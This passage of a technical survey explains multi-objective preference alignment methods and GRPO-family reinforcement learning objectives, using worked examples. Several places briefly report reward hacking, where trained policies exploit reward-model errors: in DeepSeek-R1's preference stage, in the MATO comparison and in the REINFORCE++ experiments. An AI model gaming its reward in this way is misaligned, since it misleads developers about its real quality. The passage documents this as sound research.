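None of the benchmarks measures how helpful or honest a response is when the two conflict, so they cannot show whether the method balances criteria. The single-criterion models differed so little that the choice of criterion may hardly have mattered. Good answers in UltraFeedback probably tend to score well on all four criteria, which would make the four targets similar. A fairer test would use criteria that often conflict, as helpfulness and safety do in the drain example.

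### The λ scheduler

Instead of fixing the weights, Sun and colleagues also tried to learn which values of $\lambda$ lead to good models. Their scheduler works as follows:

1. Train a model for each of several preference vectors and record its average benchmark accuracy.
2. Fit a polynomial $f(\lambda)$ that predicts the accuracy from the weights.
3. Draw ten new preference vectors at random and compute $f$ for each.
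4. During training, pick among the ten with probabilities proportional to $e^{100 f(\lambda)}$.

The researchers fitted the polynomial's 15 coefficients to only five accuracies, from the four single-criterion models and the equal mixture. Infinitely many polynomials of this form pass exactly through all five points, but the one in the paper predicts about 45.2 percent for the equal mixture, which actually scored 46.1, the highest of the five. As a result, the scheduler most often picks a weight vector with 72 percent on honesty.

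The accuracies also come from the six benchmarks used for evaluation, so the scheduler has already used information from the test. Even so, it raises the average only from 46.1 to 46.2 percent. The probability-weighted average of the ten vectors is about (0.21, 0.28, 0.30, 0.21), which is close to equal weights. The form of the loss explains why such a small change in the average weights should make so little difference.

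### Why λ does not control the trained model

The λ-DPO loss is linear in $\lambda$. Write $\mathcal{L}^{(k)}$ for the cross-entropy loss with criterion $k$ as the only target. Provided that the random weights do not depend on the prompt, their expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_\lambda\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{m}\lambda_k\,\mathcal{L}^{(k)}(\theta)\Big]=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}[\lambda_k]\,\mathcal{L}^{(k)}(\theta).$$

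Only the average weights appear on the right-hand side, so drawing $\lambda$ uniformly from all possible weight vectors gives the same expected loss as fixing every weight at $1/m$. The random draws add noise to individual updates but don't train the policy to adapt to different weights.

The policy in these formulas, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, depends only on the prompt and the parameters, so a user cannot adjust $\lambda$ after training. With weights that are equal on average, the target for the drain prompt is (0.376, 0.149, 0.100, 0.376) whether the user wants safety or helpfulness. Sun and colleagues write that changing $\lambda$ at inference personalises the model without modifying its parameters, but they report no experiment in which they do this. To compare different weights, they trained a new model for each set.

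De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) study the same distinction in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*. They point out that training a policy on random weights without showing it those weights amounts to averaging over them, and they use such a policy as their baseline for a system that users cannot control. Their work concerns reinforcement learning in general, not language models, but the argument depends only on what the policy receives as input.

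They also show why ordinary evaluations can miss the problem. Researchers often measure the quality of the set of trade-offs a system can reach, for example with the hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that the set matches or beats. This measure doesn't depend on whether the system produced each outcome in response to the right weights. Expected utility has a related fault, since it is calculated from the best outcome in the set for each weighting instead of the one the policy produced.

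De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose a direct test, the rank correlation between a criterion's weight and the reward the policy then receives on that criterion. The correlation is 1 if, for example, helpfulness rises every time its weight rises, and it should be close to zero if the weights have no effect on the policy.

### MODPO: one policy for each weighting

The most direct way to get different trade-offs is to train a separate policy for each. In multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF), developers train one reward model per criterion, then run reinforcement learning on the sum of the rewards weighted by $\lambda$. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) shows how to reach the same optimum with a DPO-style loss, multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO).

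Take the two criteria in the drain example, with weights $\lambda_h$ for helpfulness and $\lambda_s$ for safety. At the optimum for the weighted sum, DPO's formula for the reward becomes

$$\lambda_h r_h(x,y)+\lambda_s r_s(x,y)=\hat r_\theta(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x).$$

As in DPO, $Z(x)$ cancels from the difference between two responses. What is left can be solved for the difference in helpfulness, which the Bradley–Terry model turns into the probability of a helpfulness label. Fitting this probability to recorded helpfulness choices gives the loss

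$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{\lambda_h}\big(\Delta-\lambda_s\,[\,r_s(x,y_w)-r_s(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big)\Big].$$

The pairs come from the helpfulness data, $\Delta$ is the usual gap in implicit reward, and $r_s$ is a safety reward model trained beforehand. With more criteria, the bracket contains the weighted reward differences for every criterion except helpfulness. When $\lambda_h=1$, the loss is the same as DPO's.

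Suppose the scores in the example are the true rewards and the weights are equal. A helpfulness judge then prefers response 1 to response 4 in 73 percent of comparisons. At the current gap of 0.5, each label for response 1 pushes the gap up with a strength of 0.24, and each label for response 4 pushes it down with a strength of 1.76. Labels for response 4 are rarer, but their combined push is stronger, so training narrows the gap until it reaches zero, the difference between the two average scores. Response 2, the compromise, ends up 0.1 above the other three, so MODPO favours it, as logarithmic pooling does.

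This depends on the labels disagreeing at the rate that Bradley–Terry predicts. If the dataset had only one label for the pair, in favour of response 1, the loss would keep widening the gap even with a safety weight of 0.9, because the safety reward changes the size of a label's gradient but never its direction. MODPO inherits this problem with unanimous labels from DPO, so a helpfulness label can outweigh the safety weight on that pair. Training on other pairs may correct this, but the loss does not guarantee it.

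Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, and on a question-answering dataset that combines human preferences with labels for relevance, factuality and completeness. They trained a series of models with different weights on the criteria and compared the resulting Pareto fronts, the sets of trade-offs at which no criterion can improve without another getting worse. In the safety experiments with synthetic preferences, MODPO's front was at least as good as MORLHF's. Across the two tasks, MODPO matched or outperformed existing methods and needed about a third of the computation of MORLHF.

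DPO loss weighting, a simpler baseline in these experiments, trains on both preference datasets at once and multiplies each dataset's DPO loss by the weight of its criterion. It is the pairwise counterpart of λ-DPO, since both mix the criteria linearly in the loss. Both are easier to run than MODPO because neither needs a separate reward model during training.

The same safety reward model can be used for every weighting, so each additional MODPO policy takes about as much compute as one DPO run. But developers still have to train and store a separate model for every weighting they want to offer. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) notes that in practice there are many more weightings than criteria.

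### Policies that receive the weights

A single model can cover many weightings if the weights are part of its input. In the notation used for λ-DPO, this means training a policy $\pi_\theta(y\mid x,\lambda)$ to minimise

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_\lambda\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{m}\lambda_k\,\mathcal{L}^{(k)}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\lambda)\big)\Big].$$

The formula resembles the λ-DPO loss, but the average weights no longer determine the result, because the policy can behave differently at each $\lambda$. For weights of 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on safety, the linear target in the drain example is (0.665, 0.149, 0.100, 0.086). With the weights reversed, the shares of responses 1 and 4 swap. The policy can fit both targets because it is conditioned on $\lambda$. This small change would give λ-DPO its promised control, although the linear pool would still underweight response 2.

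The simplest way to give a model the weights is to write numbers into the prompt. Rewards-in-Context trains a language model on prompts that contain the response's scores, so that users can later ask for the scores they want. In *HyperDPO*, Ren, Xiao and colleagues instead use a hypernetwork, a network that produces parameters for another network. They also replace Bradley–Terry with Plackett–Luce in the DPO loss, so their method can learn from ranked lists for several criteria. Some online training methods also take the weights as input, for example *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026).

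Describing the weights in the prompt does not produce evenly spread trade-offs if the model was never trained on such prompts. *MATO* (2026) compared several methods as the weight on helpfulness fell from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.2 and the weight on humour rose by the same amount. MORLHF and Rewards-in-Context, which both use the weights in training, produced smooth and evenly spread trade-offs. Methods that only described the weights to an existing model scored well, but their results were unevenly spread along the Pareto front. A single prompt may not be enough for a model to infer how much each goal should count.

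In this comparison, the trained methods were more likely to exploit flaws in the reward models, earning high rewards with responses that were not really meaningful. A smooth front of reward scores is therefore good evidence that the weights have an effect, but weaker evidence that users would like the results.

Conditioning needs only one training run and one stored model. But this model has to learn every trade-off at once, and it can do well on average over $\lambda$ while doing badly at some weightings. *Which Preferences to Train On?* describes the expectation over weights as the standard objective and proposes an adversarial distribution of weights as an alternative.

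### Combining separately trained policies

Developers can also train one policy per criterion and combine the policies afterwards. When all of them start from the same reference policy and use the same $\beta$, the optimal policy for a weighted sum of rewards follows from the single-criterion optima. Each optimum is $\pi_k\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_k/\beta}$, and because the weights sum to one, multiplying their powers gives

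$$\prod_{k=1}^{m}\pi_k(y\mid x)^{\lambda_k}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac1\beta\sum_{k=1}^{m}\lambda_k\,r_k(x,y)\Big).$$

This is again a logarithmic pool. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, credit the result to MOD, a method that uses it to generate text without further training. If the reference policy gave the four drain responses equal probabilities and $\beta$ were 0.25, the two single-criterion policies would be the two targets used earlier. Combining them with equal weights would give the compromise distribution (0.223, 0.332, 0.223, 0.223).

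The formula applies to whole responses, but a language model generates one token at a time. A decoder can multiply the policies' probabilities for the next token and rescale them, but rescaling at every token does not in general give the same distribution as rescaling once over all complete responses. The approach also runs every policy for every token, so four criteria require roughly four times the computation of a single model. In the helpfulness and humour test, MOD still produced a front as smooth as those of MORLHF and Rewards-in-Context. *MATO* itself combines token scores for each preference in a similar way, without training a separate policy for each, and reports a much better front than the other training-free methods.

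A cheaper option is to average the parameters of the policies instead of their probabilities:

$$\theta_\lambda=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\lambda_k\,\theta_k.$$

This method is known as rewarded soups. Zhou and colleagues used a version called DPO soups as a baseline, training one model with DPO on the helpfulness preferences and another on the harmlessness preferences. Averaging their parameters produces a single model, so generating text takes no more compute than usual, and changing the weighting only requires averaging the parameters again.

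A neural network's output is not linear in its parameters, so averaging the parameters of single-criterion policies does not in general give the optimal policy for the weighted reward. It can come close if fine-tuning changes the parameters only a little. The log-probability of a response is then approximately linear in the parameters, so averaging parameters has about the same effect as averaging log-probabilities, which is logarithmic pooling. The approximation becomes less reliable as the policies move further from their common starting point, which is also when users would notice the largest differences between them.

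| Method | Where λ enters | Training runs | Models run per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ-DPO | training target | one per weighting | one |
| MODPO | training loss | one per weighting, plus reward models | one |
| Conditioned policy | model input | one | one |
| Rewarded soups | average of parameters | one per criterion | one |
| MOD | product of probabilities | one per criterion | one per criterion |

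MODPO is a reasonable choice for a few fixed weightings because it trains a policy directly for each one. If users will set the weights themselves, a conditioned policy avoids storing many models, while soups let developers reuse policies they already have.

### Alternatives to a weighted sum

The methods above that favour the compromise all maximise a weighted sum of rewards, exactly or approximately. Such a sum allows a very high score on one criterion to make up for a very low score on another. With equal weights, response 1 in the drain example has a combined score of 0.5, only slightly below response 2, even though its safety score is zero. Xiong and Singh consider a broader family of combinations for non-negative rewards:

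$$r(x,y)=\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{m}\lambda_k\,r_k(x,y)^p\Big)^{1/p},\qquad p\le1.$$

At $p=1$ this is the weighted sum. Lower values of $p$ give more influence to the criterion with the lowest score, and as $p$ approaches minus infinity only that criterion counts. In that limit, the combined scores of the drain responses are (0, 0.6, 0.5, 0). At a temperature of 0.25 they give the target (0.05, 0.54, 0.36, 0.05), which favours the compromise much more strongly than the logarithmic pool does.

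The product formula no longer works for $p\ne1$, because the combined reward is not a sum. Xiong and Singh instead define a region of acceptable average rewards and look for a policy whose average rewards, after the KL penalty, are as close to that region as possible. This breaks the problem into a series of weighted sums, which they can solve with existing methods. Once developers have a policy and a reward model for every criterion, a practical version of the algorithm needs almost no further training. It is still more complicated than choosing fixed weights, and developers have to choose $p$ and the acceptable region as well as $\lambda$.

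Another option is to set minimum standards instead of weights. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) presents MOPO, which maximises one criterion subject to lower bounds on the others and learns directly from pairwise preferences, without a reward model. If every answer to the drain question must have a safety score of at least 0.5, response 2 is the most helpful one that qualifies. Raising the bound to 0.7 leaves only the refusal.

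## How GRPO scores a group of sampled responses

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that, unlike DPO, trains online. During training, it samples several responses to each prompt, scores them, and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF, that needs fewer computing resources.

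### PPO in outline

PPO works in rounds. At the start of a round, it saves a copy of the current policy, called the old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which generates a batch of responses for a reward model to score. Training then updates the policy, often several times on the same batch. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. PPO keeps track of the difference with a ratio for every token $t$ of a response $y_i$:

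$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}.$$

The old policy changes every round, while the reference policy stays fixed or changes rarely. For each token, PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_{i,t},\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_{i,t}\big).$$

The advantage $A_{i,t}$ determines how strongly training raises or lowers the token's probability. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the allowed range with the nearest limit. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20 percent, and one with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20 percent. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum keeps the token contributing to the gradient, however large the change.

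An advantage compares the reward a response received with the expected reward. PPO trains a second network, the value model or critic, to predict the expected reward at every token. The value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because the reward model normally scores only the finished response. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds that in long chains of reasoning a model may revise what it wrote earlier, which makes the final reward even harder to predict from a partial response.

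### The GRPO algorithm

GRPO drops the value model and uses the average reward of several responses to the same prompt as the expected reward. For each prompt, it takes four steps:

1. Sample $K$ responses from the old policy. These are the sampled group.
2. Give each response a reward $r_i$.
3. Subtract the mean reward of the sampled group and divide by its standard deviation to get each response's advantage.
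4. Give every token in a response the same advantage and update the policy with PPO's clipped term and a KL penalty.

The advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)},$$

and training maximises

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\,\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big\}\Big].$$

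The penalty $D_{i,t}$ equals $u-\log u-1$, where $u$ is the reference policy's probability for the token divided by the current policy's. The penalty is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise, and its average over tokens drawn from the current policy is the KL divergence. However, training differentiates the penalty with the sampled tokens held fixed, so the resulting gradient differs from the gradient of the KL divergence. This difference affects the policy that GRPO converges to.

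Suppose the four drain responses are a sampled group, with helpfulness as the reward. The rewards (1.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.0) have a mean of 0.525 and a standard deviation of 0.356, so the advantages are (1.33, 0.21, −0.07, −1.47). Training makes responses 1 and 2 more probable and responses 3 and 4 less probable. Response 3 is almost as helpful as response 2, but its reward is just below the mean. If the old policy had produced only responses 2, 3 and 4, response 3's advantage would have been 0.51.

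Unlike a DPO label, the advantage depends on how much better one response is than another. Responses 1 and 4 differ by 2.81 in advantage, while responses 2 and 3 differ by only 0.28. But dividing by the standard deviation removes the overall scale of the rewards. Rewards of (0.10, 0.06, 0.05, 0.00) would give the same four advantages, even though the responses would be nearly equal in quality.

If all four responses received the same reward, every advantage would be zero. The standard deviation would also be zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator. The policy would learn nothing from the rewards for that prompt, and the gradient would come only from the KL penalty.

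### Results in DeepSeekMath

DeepSeek first used GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter language model for mathematics that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. It trained the model on about 144,000 questions, with 64 sampled responses per question and a KL coefficient of 0.04. Accuracy rose from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on GSM8K and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on the harder competition problems of MATH. It also rose on benchmarks outside the training data, for example from 84.6 to 88.8 percent on the Chinese benchmark CMATH.

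These results provide no evidence about clipping, because the researchers made only one update after each round of sampling. The old and current policies were still identical at that point, so every ratio was 1.

GRPO made correct answers more common without clearly extending what the model could solve. After GRPO training, the majority answer among several samples per question was correct more often, but the share of questions with at least one correct answer did not rise.

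DeepSeek later compared GRPO with PPO on MATH, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse at a common default setting, but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantages over PPO are therefore that it needs fewer computing resources and is easier to tune.

### Rewards from rules and from preference models

GRPO can use any numerical reward. The reward can be verifiable, meaning that a rule checks the response, for example by comparing a final answer with the known solution or running code against tests. It can also come from a preference model, such as the reward model in RLHF. GRPO is a preference alignment method only when it uses a preference model. DeepSeekMath used a reward model trained on labels that reflected whether answers were correct, so the results above are not evidence about preferences.

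DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known example of GRPO with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek trained it from a base model without supervised fine-tuning, rewarding it for correct answers and for following the required format. Each training step sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

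The KL coefficient was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed the policy's changes but did not keep it close to the original model.

DeepSeek-R1 went through two stages of reinforcement learning, each after a round of supervised fine-tuning. The first stage used rule-based rewards, including one for reasoning in a single language. The second stage ran for 1,700 steps and used preference rewards only in the last 400.

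For helpfulness, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses judged by DeepSeek-V3. The judge scored each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek discarded pairs with only a small difference in score. It trained a separate safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness or the safety dataset and was scored only by that dataset's reward model, so DeepSeek never had to combine the two criteria for one prompt.

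| Point in training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before first RL stage | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| After first RL stage | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Before second RL stage | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| After second RL stage | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

The first stage greatly improved mathematics performance but had mixed effects on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which use an AI judge to compare answers to general requests. Scores on both benchmarks rose sharply in the second stage. Preference rewards probably explain most of that rise, although the stage also continued training on reasoning tasks.

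The benchmarks may overstate the improvement, because DeepSeek used Arena-Hard's prompt format when it asked DeepSeek-V3 to judge the training pairs. Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous models, also provides some evidence. A week after its release, DeepSeek-R1 shared first place in the site's style-adjusted ranking.

DeepSeek limited the length of the preference stage because longer training led to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward model. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

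### Length and standard deviation: Dr. GRPO

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) identified two biases in the GRPO objective. One comes from dividing by the response length $|y_i|$. If two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens have the same advantage, each token of the longer answer gets a tenth of the weight. Training therefore penalises wrong answers less per token when they are long, and it favours shorter answers among the correct ones.

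This bias gives another explanation for why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses kept getting longer during training, which many people had read as a sign of better reasoning. Liu and colleagues also found the same division by length in several popular implementations of PPO, although PPO's standard objective does not include it.

The other bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose a rule gives each of eight responses a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. If seven are correct, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the wrong response has an advantage of −2.65. If four are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages are 1 and −1. The standard deviation is smaller for very easy and very hard questions, so dividing by it gives them more influence than they would otherwise have.

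When a prompt is nearly decided, only the rare response gets a larger advantage than it would in an evenly split group. In the sampled group with seven correct answers, each correct one has an advantage of 0.38, and the average size of all eight advantages is 0.66, compared with 1 for an even split. *What Broke & Why* (2026) therefore overstates this bias when it claims that nearly decided prompts get systematically larger advantages.

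*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) relates the whole update to the standard deviation. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the rewards in a sampled group, so that $s^2=p(1-p)$ if a share $p$ of the responses is correct. Let $g_+$ and $g_-$ be the average gradients of the log-probability for correct and wrong responses. Leaving out length, clipping and the KL penalty, the update is

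$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}A_i\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)=\frac{p(1-p)}{s}\,(g_+-g_-)=s\,(g_+-g_-).$$

Without the division by $s$, the factor is $s^2$. The sampled group with seven correct answers therefore has 66 percent of the weight of an evenly split group under GRPO and 44 percent without the division.

Liu and colleagues remove both divisions in a version they call Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives its objective as

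$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{Dr. GRPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\,\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)\Big],\qquad A_i=r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K).$$

The advantages in the drain example become (0.475, 0.075, −0.025, −0.525), so a sampled group with smaller differences in quality now has smaller advantages.

Dr. GRPO also drops the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near the reference model. Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty is unnecessary when a rule computes the reward, because the rule stays accurate however far the policy moves. This argument does not apply to a preference model, which can become inaccurate on unfamiliar text.

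In their experiments, Dr. GRPO stopped wrong answers from growing ever longer, while reasoning performance stayed about the same as with GRPO. Their full recipe raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 16.7 percent to 43.3 percent, using the same prompt template, after 27 hours of training on eight GPUs. This gain comes from reinforcement learning as a whole, so it does not measure the effect of removing the two divisions.

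### Uninformative sampled groups and clipping: DAPO

Decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimization (*DAPO* (2025)) changes other parts of GRPO. Its objective is

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{DAPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{\sum_j|y_j|}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\,\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})A_i\big)\Big].$$

DAPO keeps only prompts for which some sampled responses are correct and others are wrong. With a success rate of 90 percent and eight responses per prompt, 43 percent of groups are all correct and provide no training signal. As the policy improves, all-correct groups become more common and the useful part of each batch shrinks. DAPO's dynamic sampling keeps drawing prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) points out that this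 extra sampling takes more computation.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that advantages are biased in the groups that remain after leaving out those whose responses all receive the same reward, and that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias. If the true success rate is 10 percent and each group has eight responses, the groups with at least one correct answer have an average success rate of about 18 percent. GRPO therefore underestimates the advantage of a correct answer to a hard question.

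DAPO also raises the upper clipping limit from the usual 0.2 to 0.28. With a limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops contributing to the gradient once it reaches 0.012, while a token that starts at 0.9 can never reach its limit. The limit therefore mostly holds back rare tokens, which the policy may need to find new solutions. Over ten rounds, a rare token can become about six times as probable with the usual limit and about twelve times with DAPO's. The first RL stage of DeepSeek-R1 used $\varepsilon=10$, which let a token become eleven times as probable in a single round.

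DAPO's objective divides by the total number of tokens in the sampled group, so a token's weight no longer depends on the length of its own response. DAPO adds a length term to the reward to discourage overlong responses, as *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes. It also drops the KL penalty but, unlike Dr. GRPO, still divides by the standard deviation.

The newsletter Turing Post reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with DAPO scored 50 on AIME 2024. That score is for the whole system and does not show which of the changes helped.

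Dynamic sampling would do little with a preference model, because the model's scores are rarely exactly equal. Near-ties are the bigger problem. GRPO converts scores of (0.50, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49) into advantages of (0, 1.41, 0, −1.41), so differences that may be noise in the preference model produce full-size updates.

### One ratio per response: GSPO

In GRPO, the reward belongs to a whole response, but each token has its own ratio and clipping. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) (GSPO) instead uses one ratio per response. The plain ratio of the two policies' probabilities for a long response would vary too much. If each of 1,000 tokens became just 1 percent more probable, the ratio would be about 21,000. GSPO therefore takes the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is 1.01 in this case:

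$$\bar\rho_i=\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\Big)^{1/|y_i|},\qquad \mathcal{J}_{\text{GSPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\min\big(\bar\rho_iA_i,\,\text{clip}(\bar\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)\Big].$$

Suppose one token in a 200-token response with a negative advantage has a ratio of 3, and all the others have a ratio of 1. GRPO multiplies that token's gradient by 3, because clipping only limits decreases in probability when the advantage is negative. GSPO multiplies every token's gradient by 1.0055, so a single unusual token has little effect.

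The gradient in *HISPO* (2026) shows that GSPO still divides by the length of each response, so it does not fix the length bias that Liu and colleagues found. GSPO also still divides the rewards by their standard deviation.

GSPO often needs a narrow clipping range to stay stable, which can slow learning. This is a more practical concern than the objection in *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) that a single ratio for the whole response obscures how much each token contributed to the reward. The ratio only measures how far the policy has changed since sampling, and GRPO already gives every token in a response the same advantage.

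GSPO was designed partly to stabilise training for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested the source of GSPO's benefit by training such a model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on mathematics with two versions of the method. Both versions clipped whole responses, but only one weighted the gradient by the GSPO ratio. The learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that the clipping matters more than the weight. This was a preliminary test on one model and dataset, and neither version divided by the standard deviation.

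### Normalising over the whole batch: REINFORCE++

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, keep the division by a standard deviation but calculate it over the whole batch, which typically contains a thousand or more responses. The version for sampled groups first subtracts the mean reward for the prompt, then normalises over the batch $\mathcal{B}$:

$$A'_i=r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K),\qquad A_i=\frac{A'_i-\text{mean}_{\mathcal{B}}(A')}{\text{std}_{\mathcal{B}}(A')}.$$

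In a batch that contains only the drain responses and the four near-ties with scores of (0.50, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49), the standard deviation over all eight scores is 0.25. With that shared value, the drain responses have advantages of (1.89, 0.30, −0.10, −2.08) and the near-ties (0, 0.04, 0, −0.04). GRPO would instead give the best near-tie a slightly larger advantage than the best drain response.

In a group of $K$ sampled responses, a GRPO advantage can never exceed $\sqrt{K-1}$, or 2.65 for eight responses, because the rewards' differences from the group mean shrink along with the standard deviation that divides them. This bound contradicts Hu and colleagues' claim that advantages can "explode" when the rewards are nearly equal. The real problem is that GRPO amplifies small reward differences relative to large ones.

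A simpler version of REINFORCE++ samples only one response per prompt and calculates both the mean and the standard deviation over the batch. This allows more varied prompts, but the method can no longer distinguish a poor response from a hard prompt. If the average reward in the batch were 0.8, response 2 would have a negative advantage even if the policy rarely produced anything better for that prompt.

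Hu and colleagues tested this version on a Llama 3 policy with 8 billion parameters, using a preference model trained on about 700,000 human comparisons. REINFORCE++ scored 46.7 on Arena-Hard with one response per prompt, and GRPO scored 46.8 with four. GRPO's reward rose quickly, but its policy also moved away from the reference faster, which Hu and colleagues interpret as a sign of reward hacking. The final scores were nearly equal, so they don't show that this harmed the answers.

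The differences were larger with verifiable rewards. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the first row, the models trained on only 30 questions from AIME 2024. The last row uses the version that subtracts the mean for each prompt.

| Test | GRPO | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, after training on 30 questions | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Logic puzzles, average | 55.7 | 62.1 |
| AIME 2024, training from a base model | 19.0 | 21.0 |
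| MATH-500, training from a base model | 73.0 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics with Python tools, average | 22.6 | 24.1 |

GRPO scored 95 percent on the 30 training questions, against 71 percent for the other method, but solved none of the new ones. Such a small training set is an extreme case. In the test with Python tools, PPO scored 21.9, below both methods. Hu and colleagues also cite ScaleRL, a 16,000 GPU-hour study that found normalisation over the batch only "slightly superior" to normalisation for each prompt.

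The table below summarises how the variants differ. The REINFORCE++ row is for the version with sampled groups.

| Method | Advantage | Divides by length of | Clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | difference from mean, divided by standard deviation for the prompt | each response | each token |
| Dr. GRPO | difference from mean | nothing | each token |
| DAPO | as in GRPO, without uniform sampled groups | whole sampled group | each token, with a higher upper limit |
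| GSPO | as in GRPO | each response | each response |
| REINFORCE++ | difference from mean, divided by standard deviation over the batch | each response | each token |

### Variants in use

Recent papers use several of these variants. *ACLArena* (2026) uses GSPO throughout to train agents on a sequence of tasks, and *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) uses DAPO. *AgentMath* (2025), a system that solves math problems with tools, combines GRPO with DAPO's higher clipping limit and omits the KL penalty.

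Methods with the same name can use different losses. The code-generation framework's method is called DAPO, but its formula uses one ratio per response and weights all responses equally, whereas the original DAPO objective uses a ratio for each token and gives longer responses more weight. DeepSeek's own GRPO formulas also differ. The one in *DeepSeekMath* uses token ratios and divides by length, while the one printed in *DeepSeek-R1* uses a single ratio for the whole response and does not divide by length, even though the paper's discussion of clipping refers to individual tokens.

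## What GRPO optimises and how close it is to DPO

The RLHF objective has a known solution, and PPO is one way to approach it. GRPO began as a version of PPO that needs less compute, and its formula does not show which policy it leads to. Vojnovic and Yun found that GRPO's solution differs from RLHF's and depends on the number of responses sampled per group. Other researchers have since argued that GRPO is closer to DPO than to PPO.

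### Assumptions of the analysis

Vojnovic and Yun look for stationary policies. A policy is stationary if, when it generates the sampled responses, no other policy scores higher on GRPO's objective. They ignore clipping, which has no effect when updates are small enough to keep the new policy close to the old one. They let the policy be any distribution over the responses that the reference policy can produce.

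They also apply the ratio and the penalty to whole responses rather than to individual tokens. The two versions agree for one-token answers such as "yes" or "no", but their penalties can differ greatly for long responses.

### Sampled groups of two and large sampled groups

With two responses per group, the mean reward is halfway between the two rewards, and the standard deviation is half the distance between them. Unless the rewards tie, the advantages are therefore +1 and −1, however close the rewards are. Averaged over many sampled groups, a response's advantage is its probability of winning minus its probability of losing. GRPO then maximises the policy's chance of beating the old policy. IPO also maximises a win rate, but against the fixed distribution that produced the dataset. Nash learning, which treats alignment as a game between two policies, rewards the same win probability as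 GRPO.

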